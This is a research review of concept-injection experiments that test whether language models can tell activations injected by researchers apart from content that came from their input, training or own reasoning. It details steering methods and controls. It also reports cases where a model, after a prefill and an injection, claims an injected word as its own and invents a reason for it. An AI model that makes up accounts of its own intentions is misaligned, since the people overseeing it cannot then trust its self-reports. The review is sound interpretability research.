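# Source attribution in language models: telling injected representations from content that arises naturally

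## What it means for a model to know where a thought came from

Source attribution is a language model's ability to say where a piece of content came from. The model may have read it in the prompt, learned it in training, or worked it out during the conversation, or someone may have inserted it by altering the model's internal activity. Researchers test this ability with concept injection. They add the internal pattern for a concept to the model's computation while it runs, leave its input text unchanged, and ask the model what it notices. Because they chose the concept, they can check the answer. Researchers call the injected content a "thought", which means only that the model's activity represents it and doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

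Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a typical trial on Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by his employer, Anthropic. The prompt contained one of fifty everyday sentences, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and Lindsey added the activation pattern for an unrelated word, "bread", while the model processed the sentence. When the prompt asked what word the model thought about as it read the sentence, Opus 4.1 answered with the injected concept. When a different prompt with the same injection asked it to repeat the sentence, it did so exactly.

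So the model kept both pieces of content and gave the right one for each question, but it could do this without knowing where "bread" came from. Neither prompt mentioned an injection or the word's origin. A model could pass by retrieving one kind of information in response to "think about" and another in response to "repeat", which is roughly how Lindsey suspects it works.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

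Claude and the other models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. There are 62 layers in Gemma-3-27B, the open Google model that *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested with images. Each layer takes the vector at a position and adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and position is the activation there.

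The attention mechanism in each layer carries information from earlier positions to later ones, never backward. The activations on the word "clock" therefore cannot depend on a question that comes after it, though attention can carry information from those activations into the answer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so its output becomes part of its input. Researchers can also apply this conversion to a middle layer, using a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer scores highest at that point. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used it to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" layer by layer, and an answer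 that is "yes" in the middle layers can become "no" by the last.

### Making a concept vector and injecting it

To obtain the vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, among them desks, gondolas and vinegar, and subtracted their average. All of these prompts make the model process a request and get ready to explain something. The subtraction removes what they have in common and leaves, roughly, what is particular to bread. Lederman and Mahowald write the recipe as

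v = a_c − a_baseline

where a_c is the activation for the concept and a_baseline the activation for neutral prompts. The injection itself is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, h' is what the next layer receives in its place, and α is the injection strength.

Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of thousands. The bread prompt gives (4, 1, 5). Two baseline words, chairs and rivers, give (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1), which average to (1, 1, 1). Subtracting this average from the bread activation gives the concept vector, (3, 0, 4). When the model reads the sentence about the clock, the activation at one token is (6, 8, 0). With α = 2, the experimenter adds (6, 0, 8), and the next layer receives (12, 8, 8). The added vector and the original activation both have length 10, so a multiplier of 2 is a large disturbance here. The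 same multiplier might be a slight disturbance at another layer, so some experimenters state strength relative to the size of the activation.

The next layer receives only the total, (12, 8, 8), which doesn't show which part came from the text and which was injected. A sentence that did suggest bread might have produced nearly the same numbers. To tell the two cases apart, the model has to use other information, such as how well the concept fits the surrounding words or what the layers below the injection computed.

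Experimenters also choose where to inject. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) adds the same vector to every token of one sentence, and attention can then carry its effect to later tokens. Lindsey's bread trial likewise limits the injection to the sentence, so when the model answers "bread" it must have retrieved the concept from earlier positions. In his test of whether a model notices an injection at all, he starts injecting just before the question and continues while the model writes. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the vector also pushes the model directly toward saying the word as it writes. This push, which researchers call steering, requires no self-knowledge.

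A concept vector for bread contains more than the idea of bread. Lindsey recorded it while the model was responding to text about bread and was about to talk about bread. He gives the first fact as a reason an injection might make a model "hallucinate" text, and the second as a reason it might be mistaken for a plan to speak. An injected vector may therefore already represent bread partly as something the model has read or intends to say.

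### Four places a thought can come from

A claim about where some content came from is true if removing that source would have removed the content, and false otherwise. In a transformer, there are four main possible sources.

- The current input. "Bread" comes from the input if the prompt or image contains it or suggests it, and if changing that passage would remove it. This is context-derived content. Earlier turns of a conversation belong here as well, since they are still part of the text that the model processes.
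- Memory stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. A question about the capital of France does not contain the word "Paris". Memory is the right attribution if a model with different training would have produced something else from the same question.
- The model's own inference or intention. It may combine two premises into a conclusion that appears in neither, or settle on a word before writing it. The attribution is true if the activations represented the content before the model put it into words, and if the words depended on that earlier state.
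- Outside intervention. Someone changed the activations, or wrote part of the model's reply for it (a prefill). Here the same weights and the same prompt, without the interference, would not have given rise to the content.

Treating a thought's sources as separate is an idealization, because everything a transformer computes depends on both its weights and its input. If a prompt about toast and butter leads the model to think of bread, that thought comes partly from reading, partly from memory and partly from inference. Lindsey paired fifty sentences with fifty concepts at random, and one of the sentences is about fresh bread baking in an oven. If that sentence were paired with the "bread" vector, the concept would have two true sources. A prefill is also hard to classify, because someone other than the model wrote it, but it reaches the model as ordinary text in the place where the model's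 own words normally appear. An experiment can score source attribution only if it is designed so that one source makes the difference, so most experiments inject a concept unrelated to the prompt.

### How people judge the source of a memory

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem since the early 1980s. Johnson and Raye (1981) introduced the term reality monitoring for the processes by which people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, restate the central claim that people do not usually store the source of a memory when they form it, but work it out later from the memory's characteristics. For example, a memory of seeing a film tends to be rich in details of sensation, time and place, while a memory of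 a fantasy contains more about the mental work of producing it.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, extended this into a general account of how people attribute experiences to sources. (This is the psychologist D. Stephen Lindsay, not Jack Lindsey, who ran the injection experiments.) They argue that people judge the source by qualities of the experience, sometimes quickly and sometimes deliberately, and that the criteria are flexible. A later encyclopedia entry by Johnson and Mitchell, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives an example of deliberate judgment, in which you vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party but doubt the memory when you recall that Frank was out of town.

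If people judge a thought's origin from its features, misleading features should cause mistakes, and experiments show that they do. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, cite an experiment in which people heard some words from a speaker and imagined others. They were more likely to later mistake an imagined word for a heard one if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice. Finke and colleagues showed people halves of symmetrical shapes and had one group imagine the complete shapes, which took less effort when the axis of symmetry was vertical than when it was horizontal. The imagining group was worse than a control group at remembering whether it had seen a half or a whole, but only for the vertical shapes. Presumably the extra effort for horizontal shapes left a trace that helped people recognize the image as their own.

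Johnson and Mitchell add that correct and mistaken attributions come from the same processes. A run of correct answers may therefore show only that the usual cues happened to be accurate, not that the person has access to a reliable label.

Much of this carries over to a transformer. The residual stream is a sum without source labels, so a model that attributes content correctly must also be inferring the source from some property of the activations. The theory also suggests that an injected concept should be easy to mistake for something the model read or saw, because it arrives without the intermediate steps that would normally lead up to it, much like a mental image that formed without effort.

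The analogy is weaker for the input, because a transformer can look back at its prompt, while a person cannot replay a past event. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a human reality-monitoring task in which the second word of a pair came from either the user or the model. When the question about the source followed within the same trial, all six recognized their own words 100% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues attributed this to simple retrieval rather than source monitoring, since the word was still in the context. When the questions came after a whole block of word pairs and the models got no feedback, accuracy was 76% for the user's words and 38% for their own. Guessing would give 50%, so the models tended to credit the user with words they had produced themselves. People err in the same direction. Garrison and colleagues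 tested 45 volunteers on pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy" and found that they mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

The human theory has no proper counterpart to outside intervention, because it deals mainly with what people perceive, think, imagine or dream. Garrison and colleagues do mention patients with schizophrenia who have the delusion that an outside force is influencing their actions, but a model in an injection experiment would be correct to report such an influence. Lindsey notes that models never encounter concept injection in training, so whatever lets them notice it must have developed for some other purpose. It would be surprising if such a mechanism were well calibrated for detecting injections. Researchers working on transformers must also use measurable properties of activations in place of the qualities of experience that the psychologists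 describe. Lindsey leaves open whether models have subjective experience.

### Detection, identification and source attribution

A fully correct report in an injection experiment requires detection (reporting that something was injected), identification (naming the injected concept correctly) and source attribution (assigning a piece of content to the place it came from). Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues test all three on every trial by asking the model to name the main object it sees in an image, say whether there was an injection, and name the injected thought. In one trial, they showed Gemma-3-27B an image of a laptop and injected "airplane". The model correctly reported a visible laptop, an injection and the thought "airplane".

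Models often detect an injection but misidentify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 different concepts into Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and collected 4,733 answers in which the model correctly reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept. About three quarters of those answers were "apple". In a sense, these answers were also wrong about the source, because they attributed to the injection a concept that nobody had injected. Lindsey found something similar with random vectors, which stand for no known concept. At high injection strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 such trials, and the words it offered followed no pattern. In the image experiments, the smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections and gave the exact word in 3.3% of trials.

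In the opposite case, the model denies any injection but the injected concept still appears in its reply. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured a version of this in Qwen3.5-4B. Under injection, the model gave the injected word in 21% of trials when asked for the first word that came to mind, but it reported an injected thought in fewer than 3% when asked about injected thoughts. Ordinary steering is enough to explain why the word appears, and the low reporting rate gives little evidence that the model detected the injection.

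A model can also identify content correctly but misattribute its source. Lindsey wrote "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply as a prefill and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 correctly called it an accident. When he repeated the exchange with the "bread" vector added to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model claimed the word as its own and invented a reason for it. In the image experiments, an injection of "pizza" led Gemma-3-27B to describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. The same model made the opposite mistake under a reworded prompt with no injection, when it was shown a picture of an apple and reported "temptation" as an injected thought.

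Source attribution can partly succeed even when detection fails. When the picture shows an object unrelated to the injected concept, Gemma-3-27B usually names the object correctly as what it sees but misses the injected concept.

This makes a single success rate hard to interpret. Lindsey counts an answer from Opus 4.1 as a success only if it reports an injection and then names the concept, which happened for about 20% of injections at the best layer and strength. For their main score, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also require that the model not list the concept as visible. They point out that a fall in such a score does not show which part of the report went wrong, so they also publish the rates of detection and of visual misreports.

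### Lindsey's four criteria

A model's report on its own state may be entirely correct without involving introspection. Lindsey counts such a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions.

Accuracy means that the description is true. Models often fail already at this point, for example by claiming knowledge they don't have.

A model's description of its internal state is grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. When a model calls itself a transformer, the description is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and would repeat it without inspecting anything. Concept injection is well suited to testing for grounding because the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it.

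Internality means that the injected representation influences the model's report without passing through the model's visible output. In one trial Opus 4.1 denied an injection, called its state its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The report was correct, but anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model has reported the injection by the time it first mentions the concept.

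The last condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal in origin, but the model may have registered nothing about its own state before producing the word. Lindsey therefore requires the model to represent internally that it has the thought, in addition to the thought itself. He tests for this with a yes-or-no question about injected thoughts, since a push toward "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He regards the results as indirect evidence and says that he has not demonstrated such representations directly.

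There is some dispute about whether a bare "yes" shows introspection, since merely registering that something is unusual might not count. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which adopts the four criteria, takes the more generous view that noticing an internal change counts, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. On that view, a model that answers "yes, apple" when the injected concept is bread has introspected, though it has learned very little about its own contents.

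None of the four criteria covers where a thought came from, and the prefill experiment shows why that matters. When Opus 4.1 claimed the word "bread" as its own, its claim depended on its earlier activations, which did represent bread. The claim was grounded and arguably a fair reading of the model's state, but it was wrong about how that state had come about.

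## Asking whether a thought was injected, and ruling out false successes

A model has to notice a thought before it can say where the thought came from. Most injection experiments therefore start by asking the model whether a thought was injected, using a form of yes-or-no question that Lindsey introduced. A model can answer "yes" for reasons unrelated to noticing a thought, and much of the later research tries to rule those reasons out.

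### Lindsey's injected-thoughts test

In the prompt, the experimenter explains that they are a researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's activations, and that half of the trials will contain an injection and half will be controls. After the model acknowledges this, the experimenter asks whether it detects an injected thought on Trial 1 and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins at the line break before "Trial 1", so it affects the question and the answer but not the explanation.

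Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it met four conditions:

- It says that there is an injected thought.
- It names the right concept.
- It reports the injection before it first mentions the concept.
- It is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at injection strength 2 and at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Strength 4 worked about as well. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, and neither did any other production Claude model that Lindsey tested. With zero false alarms in 100 trials, the actual rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%.

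In some successful answers, the model gave a reason for attributing the thought to an outside source. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 said that the thought felt artificial because there was "no contextual reason" for it to be thinking about stars. The psychological theory of source monitoring describes this kind of inference. But Lindsey warns that the model may have made up such details, since the experiment can verify only whether it detected the injection and named the concept correctly.

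Whether a model avoids false alarms depends on its training and on the wording of the question. Base models, which have had pretraining but not the later training that makes an assistant, often reported injections that had not happened, and none did better with an injection than without. Some "helpful-only" Claude models, whose training discourages refusals, also gave frequent false alarms. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant". When Lindsey asked the ordinary Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, it said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection hinted at the right concept. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate for exactly the same prompt.

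Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure does not describe current Claude models. Attempts to reproduce the result on open models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. Lederman and Mahowald did get detections from Llama 3.1 405B, but only at high injection strengths. At lower strengths, it reported fewer than a quarter of injections even at the best layer. Differences in injection strength or in what counts as a success might explain the conflict.

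### A general push toward "yes"

An injected vector affects everything that later layers compute, including the logits for "yes" and "no". If it makes "yes" more likely regardless of the question, the model will appear to detect injections. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often.

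Godet, in *Introspection or confusion?*, argues that this check is too weak, because answer rates can hide a large change in the logits. Suppose that "yes" starts 4 logits below "no" when the question is about injections, and 12 below when the question is whether 1+1=3. An injection raises "yes" by 6 in both cases. On the question about injections, the probability of "yes" goes from 2% to 88% (ignoring all other answers). On the arithmetic question, it stays below 1%. The injection shifted both logits equally, but the answer rates make it seem that the model detected the injection without becoming more inclined to say "yes" in general.

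Godet found this pattern in Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters. He injected a vector for text in capital letters, made from the difference between "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and the same greeting in ordinary type. He measured the gap between "yes" and "no" for a question about injected thoughts and for the question about 1+1=3. The two gaps rose together as he increased the injection strength, and they also matched when he varied the layer. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "yes" about the injection and "no" about the arithmetic, so a test at that strength alone would have looked like a success. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way. His explanation is that a disturbance tends to pull the gap toward zero, so a model that starts with a confident "no" will move toward "yes" on any question.

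Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the effect more precisely on Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a vector into a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked whether the model detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, "yes" scored 3.96 logits below "no". They adjusted for this baseline, so a rise in "yes" could count as a detection even if "no" still scored higher. By this measure, the model was 97.3% accurate when they injected at the lowest layer and the greatest strength. The average rise there was 3.19 logits, which left "yes" about 0.8 logits below "no".

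The same injections raised "yes" by 3.22 logits on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on these questions and on the question about the model's own state had a correlation of 0.999. Shifts can be highly correlated even if one is much larger, so their sizes matter more, and these differed by only 0.01 logits on average. In the upper three quarters of the network, the injections pushed both answers slightly toward "no". These results give no evidence that Llama 3.1 8B treated the question about its own state differently from the factual ones.

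*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.999 on this model, with 1+1=3 as the control question, but takes it as evidence against a yes-bias. This seems mistaken. The paper's main support is that the gap between "yes" and "no" on the control question averaged about zero, but a normally working model should strongly prefer "no" on that question. An average of zero is what Godet's account predicts for a confused model.

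The evidence from larger models is more favorable. Lederman and Mahowald put 20 unrelated questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 750 injection trials per question. Among the questions that Qwen normally answers with "no", injection produced many more yeses on only one. That question was whether Qwen has a special interest in fruits, which fits its habit of guessing "apple". Their logit-lens comparison of "yes" and "no" partly answers Godet's objection to counting answers. On the unrelated questions, injections mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level. When the question was about injected thoughts, the ratio rose by a factor of a million or more, even on trials where the model ended up denying the injection.

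That does not rule out a narrower bias toward accepting strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald kept the format of the test, including the statement that half the trials were controls, but asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It always said no without an injection, but said yes in as many as 12–16% of trials with one, compared with detection rates of 30–60% when asked about injections into its own mind. They also asked Qwen whether it could see images, feel its hands or see the user's face. Injections made it somewhat more likely to say yes, though less likely than it was to report an injected thought.

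A reader of Godet's post repeated his test on Gemma 2 9B and 27B and found that the result depended on the concept. For "sandwich" and "bicycle", answers to the question about injections shifted toward "yes" at lower injection strengths than answers to the control question did. For "confusion", both shifted together. Averaging over many concepts could hide both patterns. A general push toward "yes" seems to explain the whole result in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Small, and at most part of it in larger open models. For Claude, Lindsey published only answer rates, so Godet's objection remains unanswered until someone with access to the model publishes the logits.

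### Naming the concept without noticing it

Lindsey's test also requires the model to name the concept, and a general push toward "yes" would not explain a correct name. However, the injection can supply the name as well. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a problem that affects many experiments on self-knowledge. In causal bypassing, an intervention makes a model's self-report accurate without acting through the state being reported. For example, a model trained to take risks might then call itself a risk-taker. The training may have taught it the behavior and the description separately, in which case the description would not depend on the model's tendencies.

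In an injection experiment, steering can lead a model to name the injected thought correctly even if the model hasn't detected it. If the model says "yes" for an unrelated reason, the "bread" vector can still make it say "bread" when it goes on to name the thought. Morris and Plunkett therefore consider correct naming much less informative than detection. They could see no way for a vector for capital letters to make a model report an injection unless the model had registered the change in its own state.

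The push toward "yes" in small models is one such way. Derek Shiller, whom Lindsey credits with inspiring a further control, suggested another in a comment on their post. A playwright might bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play about a neuroscientist, then write a scene in which the scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. The patient says yes, he sees an aardvark, though the playwright himself doesn't see one. Similarly, an "ocean" vector might incline a model to talk about the ocean, and claiming to detect an injected thought would be a natural way to bring it up.

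Lindsey responded by instructing the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injected thought, so it could bring up the ocean after either answer. Opus 4.1's detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, close to the original result. This counts against Shiller's explanation, although 50 trials are too few to reveal a modest drop. Another participant in the discussion proposed a harder test, in which the experimenter tells the model that the injected thoughts are about one concept but injects a different one. If the model had been answering "yes" only because that let it mention the injected concept, it should then tend to answer "no".

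A more direct control measures how often steering alone produces the right word. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B the same injections under two prompts. One asked about injected thoughts, and the other asked for "the first single word that comes to your mind" without mentioning injections. The model gave the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials under the first prompt and 3.3% under the second, so steering alone seems to explain only about a tenth of its correct answers. Two other models gave the exact word less often under the first prompt than under the second. The rates were 3.3% and 8.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 6.0% and 10.7% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so these models' few correct answers are no evidence of introspection.

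This control may underestimate the effect of steering, because a model can have a favorite answer when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B's favorite without any injection was "Sun". A strong favorite could displace an injected word that would have appeared in a different sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald also separated detection from steering by including a condition in which they stopped injecting before the model began to write. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the correct concept much less often, especially when they injected in the middle and later layers. So the model can detect an injection without the vector's continued influence, but often needs that influence to name the concept.

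### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald conclude from these results that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect an anomaly without identifying what it is about. Their main evidence is the large number of wrong guesses across the 821 concepts they injected. Most of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

The order of events within the answers supports this conclusion. In many trials, the first word already showed whether the model claimed to detect an injection. Wrong guesses about the content appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. If the model had identified the concept when it detected the injection, correct names should not have taken longer than wrong ones. Instead, the model seems to detect something and then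 tend toward a default answer, naming the concept correctly only if steering is strong enough to override that default.

Qwen's default guess reflects its usual choice of words. Asked to name a word, with no injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 96.9%. Llama 3.1 405B rarely gives "apple" more than 2% on such requests, yet "apple" was also its most common wrong guess, at 21.3% of the total, so its wrong guesses cannot come only from its usual choice of words. Lederman and Mahowald compare them to the plausible stories people tell about the causes of their own behavior when they have no access to the real causes.

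Content-agnostic detection makes source attribution harder to establish. If "yes" comes from an anomaly signal and "bread" comes from steering, the answer "yes, the thought is about bread" has two independent causes. The model has not linked the anomaly to the concept, even though its answer implies that it has. It might give the same "yes" with any concept that was prominent at the time, including one it had just read.

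### Asking about another model's thoughts

An injected vector might also make the prompt seem strange. The model could then infer from this apparent strangeness that something is wrong, without special access to its own state. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by showing a model a transcript in which a researcher asks a second model about injected thoughts. They injected the vector into the first model and asked it whether the second had received an injection. The first model had no evidence about this, so it should report an injection only if its own disturbed processing affected its judgment of the text.

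In many layers, models reported injections in the other model about as often as in themselves, but in the early layers they reported far more in themselves. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states, but the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they used equally long prompts about the model itself, including one about its "current internals", detection in the early layers fell to a similar level. With a short prompt about another model, models reported injections in that model more often, though often still less than in themselves.

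Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in the direct-access interpretation. The remaining gap may be real, but a result that changes this much with prompt length is weak evidence for it. Their experiments better support the claim that large models respond to an anomaly than the claim that the models know the anomaly is in themselves.

### Asking which sentence received the injection

Researchers can avoid the bias toward "yes" by asking a question that has no "yes" answer. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences and injected a vector into the tokens of one. They told the model that one sentence had an injected thought and asked it to complete a statement with that sentence's number. They took the number with the highest logit as the model's answer.

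If the injection raised every number's logit equally, the model's answer would not change. If it always favored a particular number, such as 3, the model would be right only one time in ten, because Hahami and colleagues injected into each of the ten sentences in turn. The words stayed the same throughout, so the model could not work out the answer from them.

Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. With injection strengths suited to each layer, it was 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4. It fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8. Accuracy depended on the layer in a similar way when the model had to judge which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The model could therefore locate early-layer injections quite accurately, even though its yes-or-no answers carried no information about them.

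Godet ran a similar test with five sentences on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose above chance at around a billion parameters and improved with size. Gemma-3-27B reached 98% for injections at layer 18 of 62, though from only 50 predictions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the same model was best at naming injected concepts when they injected at layer 37, so model size alone does not explain the difference in layers. The layers probably differ because a vector on an earlier sentence needs several layers of attention to reach the answer, while Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added theirs directly at the positions where the model writes.

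Godet's readers found another explanation for high accuracy on this task, which he had concluded must reflect introspection. One reader changed the text of one sentence without altering the activations. When that sentence contained typos, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B picked it as the one with the injected thought in 100% of predictions. When it was in French, they picked it in 87%. They picked sentences with real injections about 90% of the time. The reader then had the model choose between a sentence full of typos and an injected one, and it chose the typos 94% of the time and the injection 6%. Warning the model that one of the sentences might be a decoy barely helped.

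Another reader asked Qwen2.5-14B which sentence was the most abstract, and it picked the injected sentence 90% of the time, as often as when asked about injected thoughts. It rarely picked that sentence when asked which one it preferred, which rules out the injection simply attaching the injected sentence's number to every answer. The model seems to pick the sentence that stands out in whatever respect fits the question.

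Localization is therefore good evidence that information about the injection reaches the answer, and that the injection does more than push all answers in the same direction. It is poor evidence of detection, because the prompt already states that an injection took place. It is also poor evidence of source attribution, because the models attributed something plainly in the text to an injection.

### Noticing an injection or noticing damage

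Any large enough vector disrupts a model, so a model that reports an injection might be responding to the disruption rather than the concept. The usual control is to inject a random vector of the same length as the concept vector. Gemma-3-27B reported none of 150 random injections, compared with 45% of concept injections. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, reported 21% of random injections and 30% of concept injections, so most of its detections may be responses to the disruption.

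Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so random vectors should match the intervention's effect on the rest of the computation rather than its length. He achieved this match for only one of his eight models. For another, the random vectors had too large an effect, and for the remaining six he used random vectors of a fixed length. He also compares each report with the guess of a text-only observer, a copy of the model that sees only the visible output. If the observer guesses just as well, an outsider could have worked out everything in the report.

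Ferrara scored the models by how well their reports separated altered runs from sham runs, in which he asked the same questions but changed nothing. The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a random altered run gets a higher detection score than a random sham run, with ties counted as half. For plain yes-or-no answers, it works out as

AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

where H is the rate of "yes" on altered runs and F the rate on sham runs. A model that always says "yes" scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses. Opus 4.1, with about 20% successes and no false alarms, would score at least 0.6.

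Ferrara's eight open models, which had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, scored 0.5007 overall, and his statistics rule out an advantage of even 0.0015. A model he had trained to report such changes scored almost 1, so the method could detect success. He intervened on attention heads and other components as well as the residual stream, so the result is not a direct replication of Lindsey's test. But it agrees with what Hahami and colleagues found for yes-or-no questions on a model of similar size.

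One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. But when he asked how confident it was, its stated confidence was lower after an intervention, and this difference separated altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647. Counting yes answers would have missed the difference, just as it can miss a shift in the logits. Lower confidence could also come from a general disturbance, so it is not yet evidence that the model identified what had happened.

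### A checklist of controls

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran most of the available controls together on Gemma-3-27B. Besides the comparisons with steering and random directions, they recorded 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. They injected concepts while asking 100 factual questions whose answer is no, and the model never answered "yes". They also compared the model's answers with concepts other than the ones they had injected (shuffled labels) and found no matches. Godet's objection to Lindsey applies to them too, because they counted answers to the factual questions rather than comparing logits.

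| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without an injection, under the same prompt | A habit of reporting injections | Changes in the answer that the injection causes without the model noticing it |
| Unrelated questions whose answer is no, under the same injection | A push toward "yes" on every question, if the experimenter compares logits | A greater willingness to accept strange claims |
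| Random directions | A reaction to any disturbance of the same length | Greater damage from concept vectors than from random ones |
| Shuffled labels | Lucky matches from favorite guesses or lenient grading | Correct names that come from steering |
| A steering-only prompt | Correct names that steering would produce without any question about injections | Differences between the prompts, such as a favorite first word |
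| Scoring the first token of the answer | Inferences that the model makes from reading its own answer | A push toward "yes" |

In first-token scoring, the experimenter reads the logits for "yes" and "no" before the model has written anything. This is stricter than Lindsey's requirement that the model report the injection before it mentions the concept. But a push toward "yes" affects the first token most directly, so this score is only useful alongside the same score on unrelated questions.

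None of these six controls tests source attribution, because they vary the injection and the question but never give the model the same concept through its input. A model could pass all six by reporting an injected thought whenever something fits poorly with its prompt. Ferrara cites work by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. To test source attribution, an experimenter has to inject a concept in some trials and put the same concept in the text in others, then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

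## Telling an injected concept from one suggested by the text

An experiment that has only injection trials and no-injection trials cannot test source attribution, because the model is in an unusual state whenever researchers alter its activations and in an ordinary state otherwise. A model that reports an injection whenever its state is unusual will score the same as one that reports an injection only when someone has altered its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this objection to Lindsey's injected-thoughts test. Claude's accuracy on that test therefore cannot show whether it was reporting an intervention or merely an unusual state.

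These two explanations make different predictions only when something other than an injection, such as the text of the prompt, makes the model's state unusual. For example, if a prompt firmly instructs the model to talk about sushi, the activations will represent sushi strongly without any injection. A model that can identify the source of its representations should attribute this one to the prompt.

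### A thought and a sentence on the same tokens

Lindsey's experiment with the ticking clock and the word "bread" was a first attempt to separate thoughts from text. He injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence, to check whether the model would mistake the concept for something it had read.

The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a concept, with two separate prompts for each pair. In one, the model had to say what word it thought about while reading the sentence. To score the answer, another model chose the word most closely related to it from a list of the injected word and nine random ones, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. In the other, the model had to repeat the sentence exactly.

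Claude Opus 4.1 did well on both prompts only at intermediate injection strengths and within a limited range of layers. Presumably a weaker injection left too little of the concept to retrieve, and a stronger one interfered with the sentence. The best layer was the same as in the injected-thoughts test. Lindsey also compared Claude models by the share of pairs for which they answered both prompts correctly. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and every model he tested did well above chance. He scored each model at its own best layer and strength, so the scores show what the models can do under favorable conditions.

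These results rule out the simplest kind of hallucination, in which the injected word replaces or joins the words in the text. The model holds two kinds of information about the same tokens, and the question determines which kind it uses to answer. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because earlier research had shown that middle and late layers represent text at a more abstract level than the words themselves. He does find it notable that asking the model for a "thought" gives it access to the injected concept, and that the concept doesn't override what the model read.

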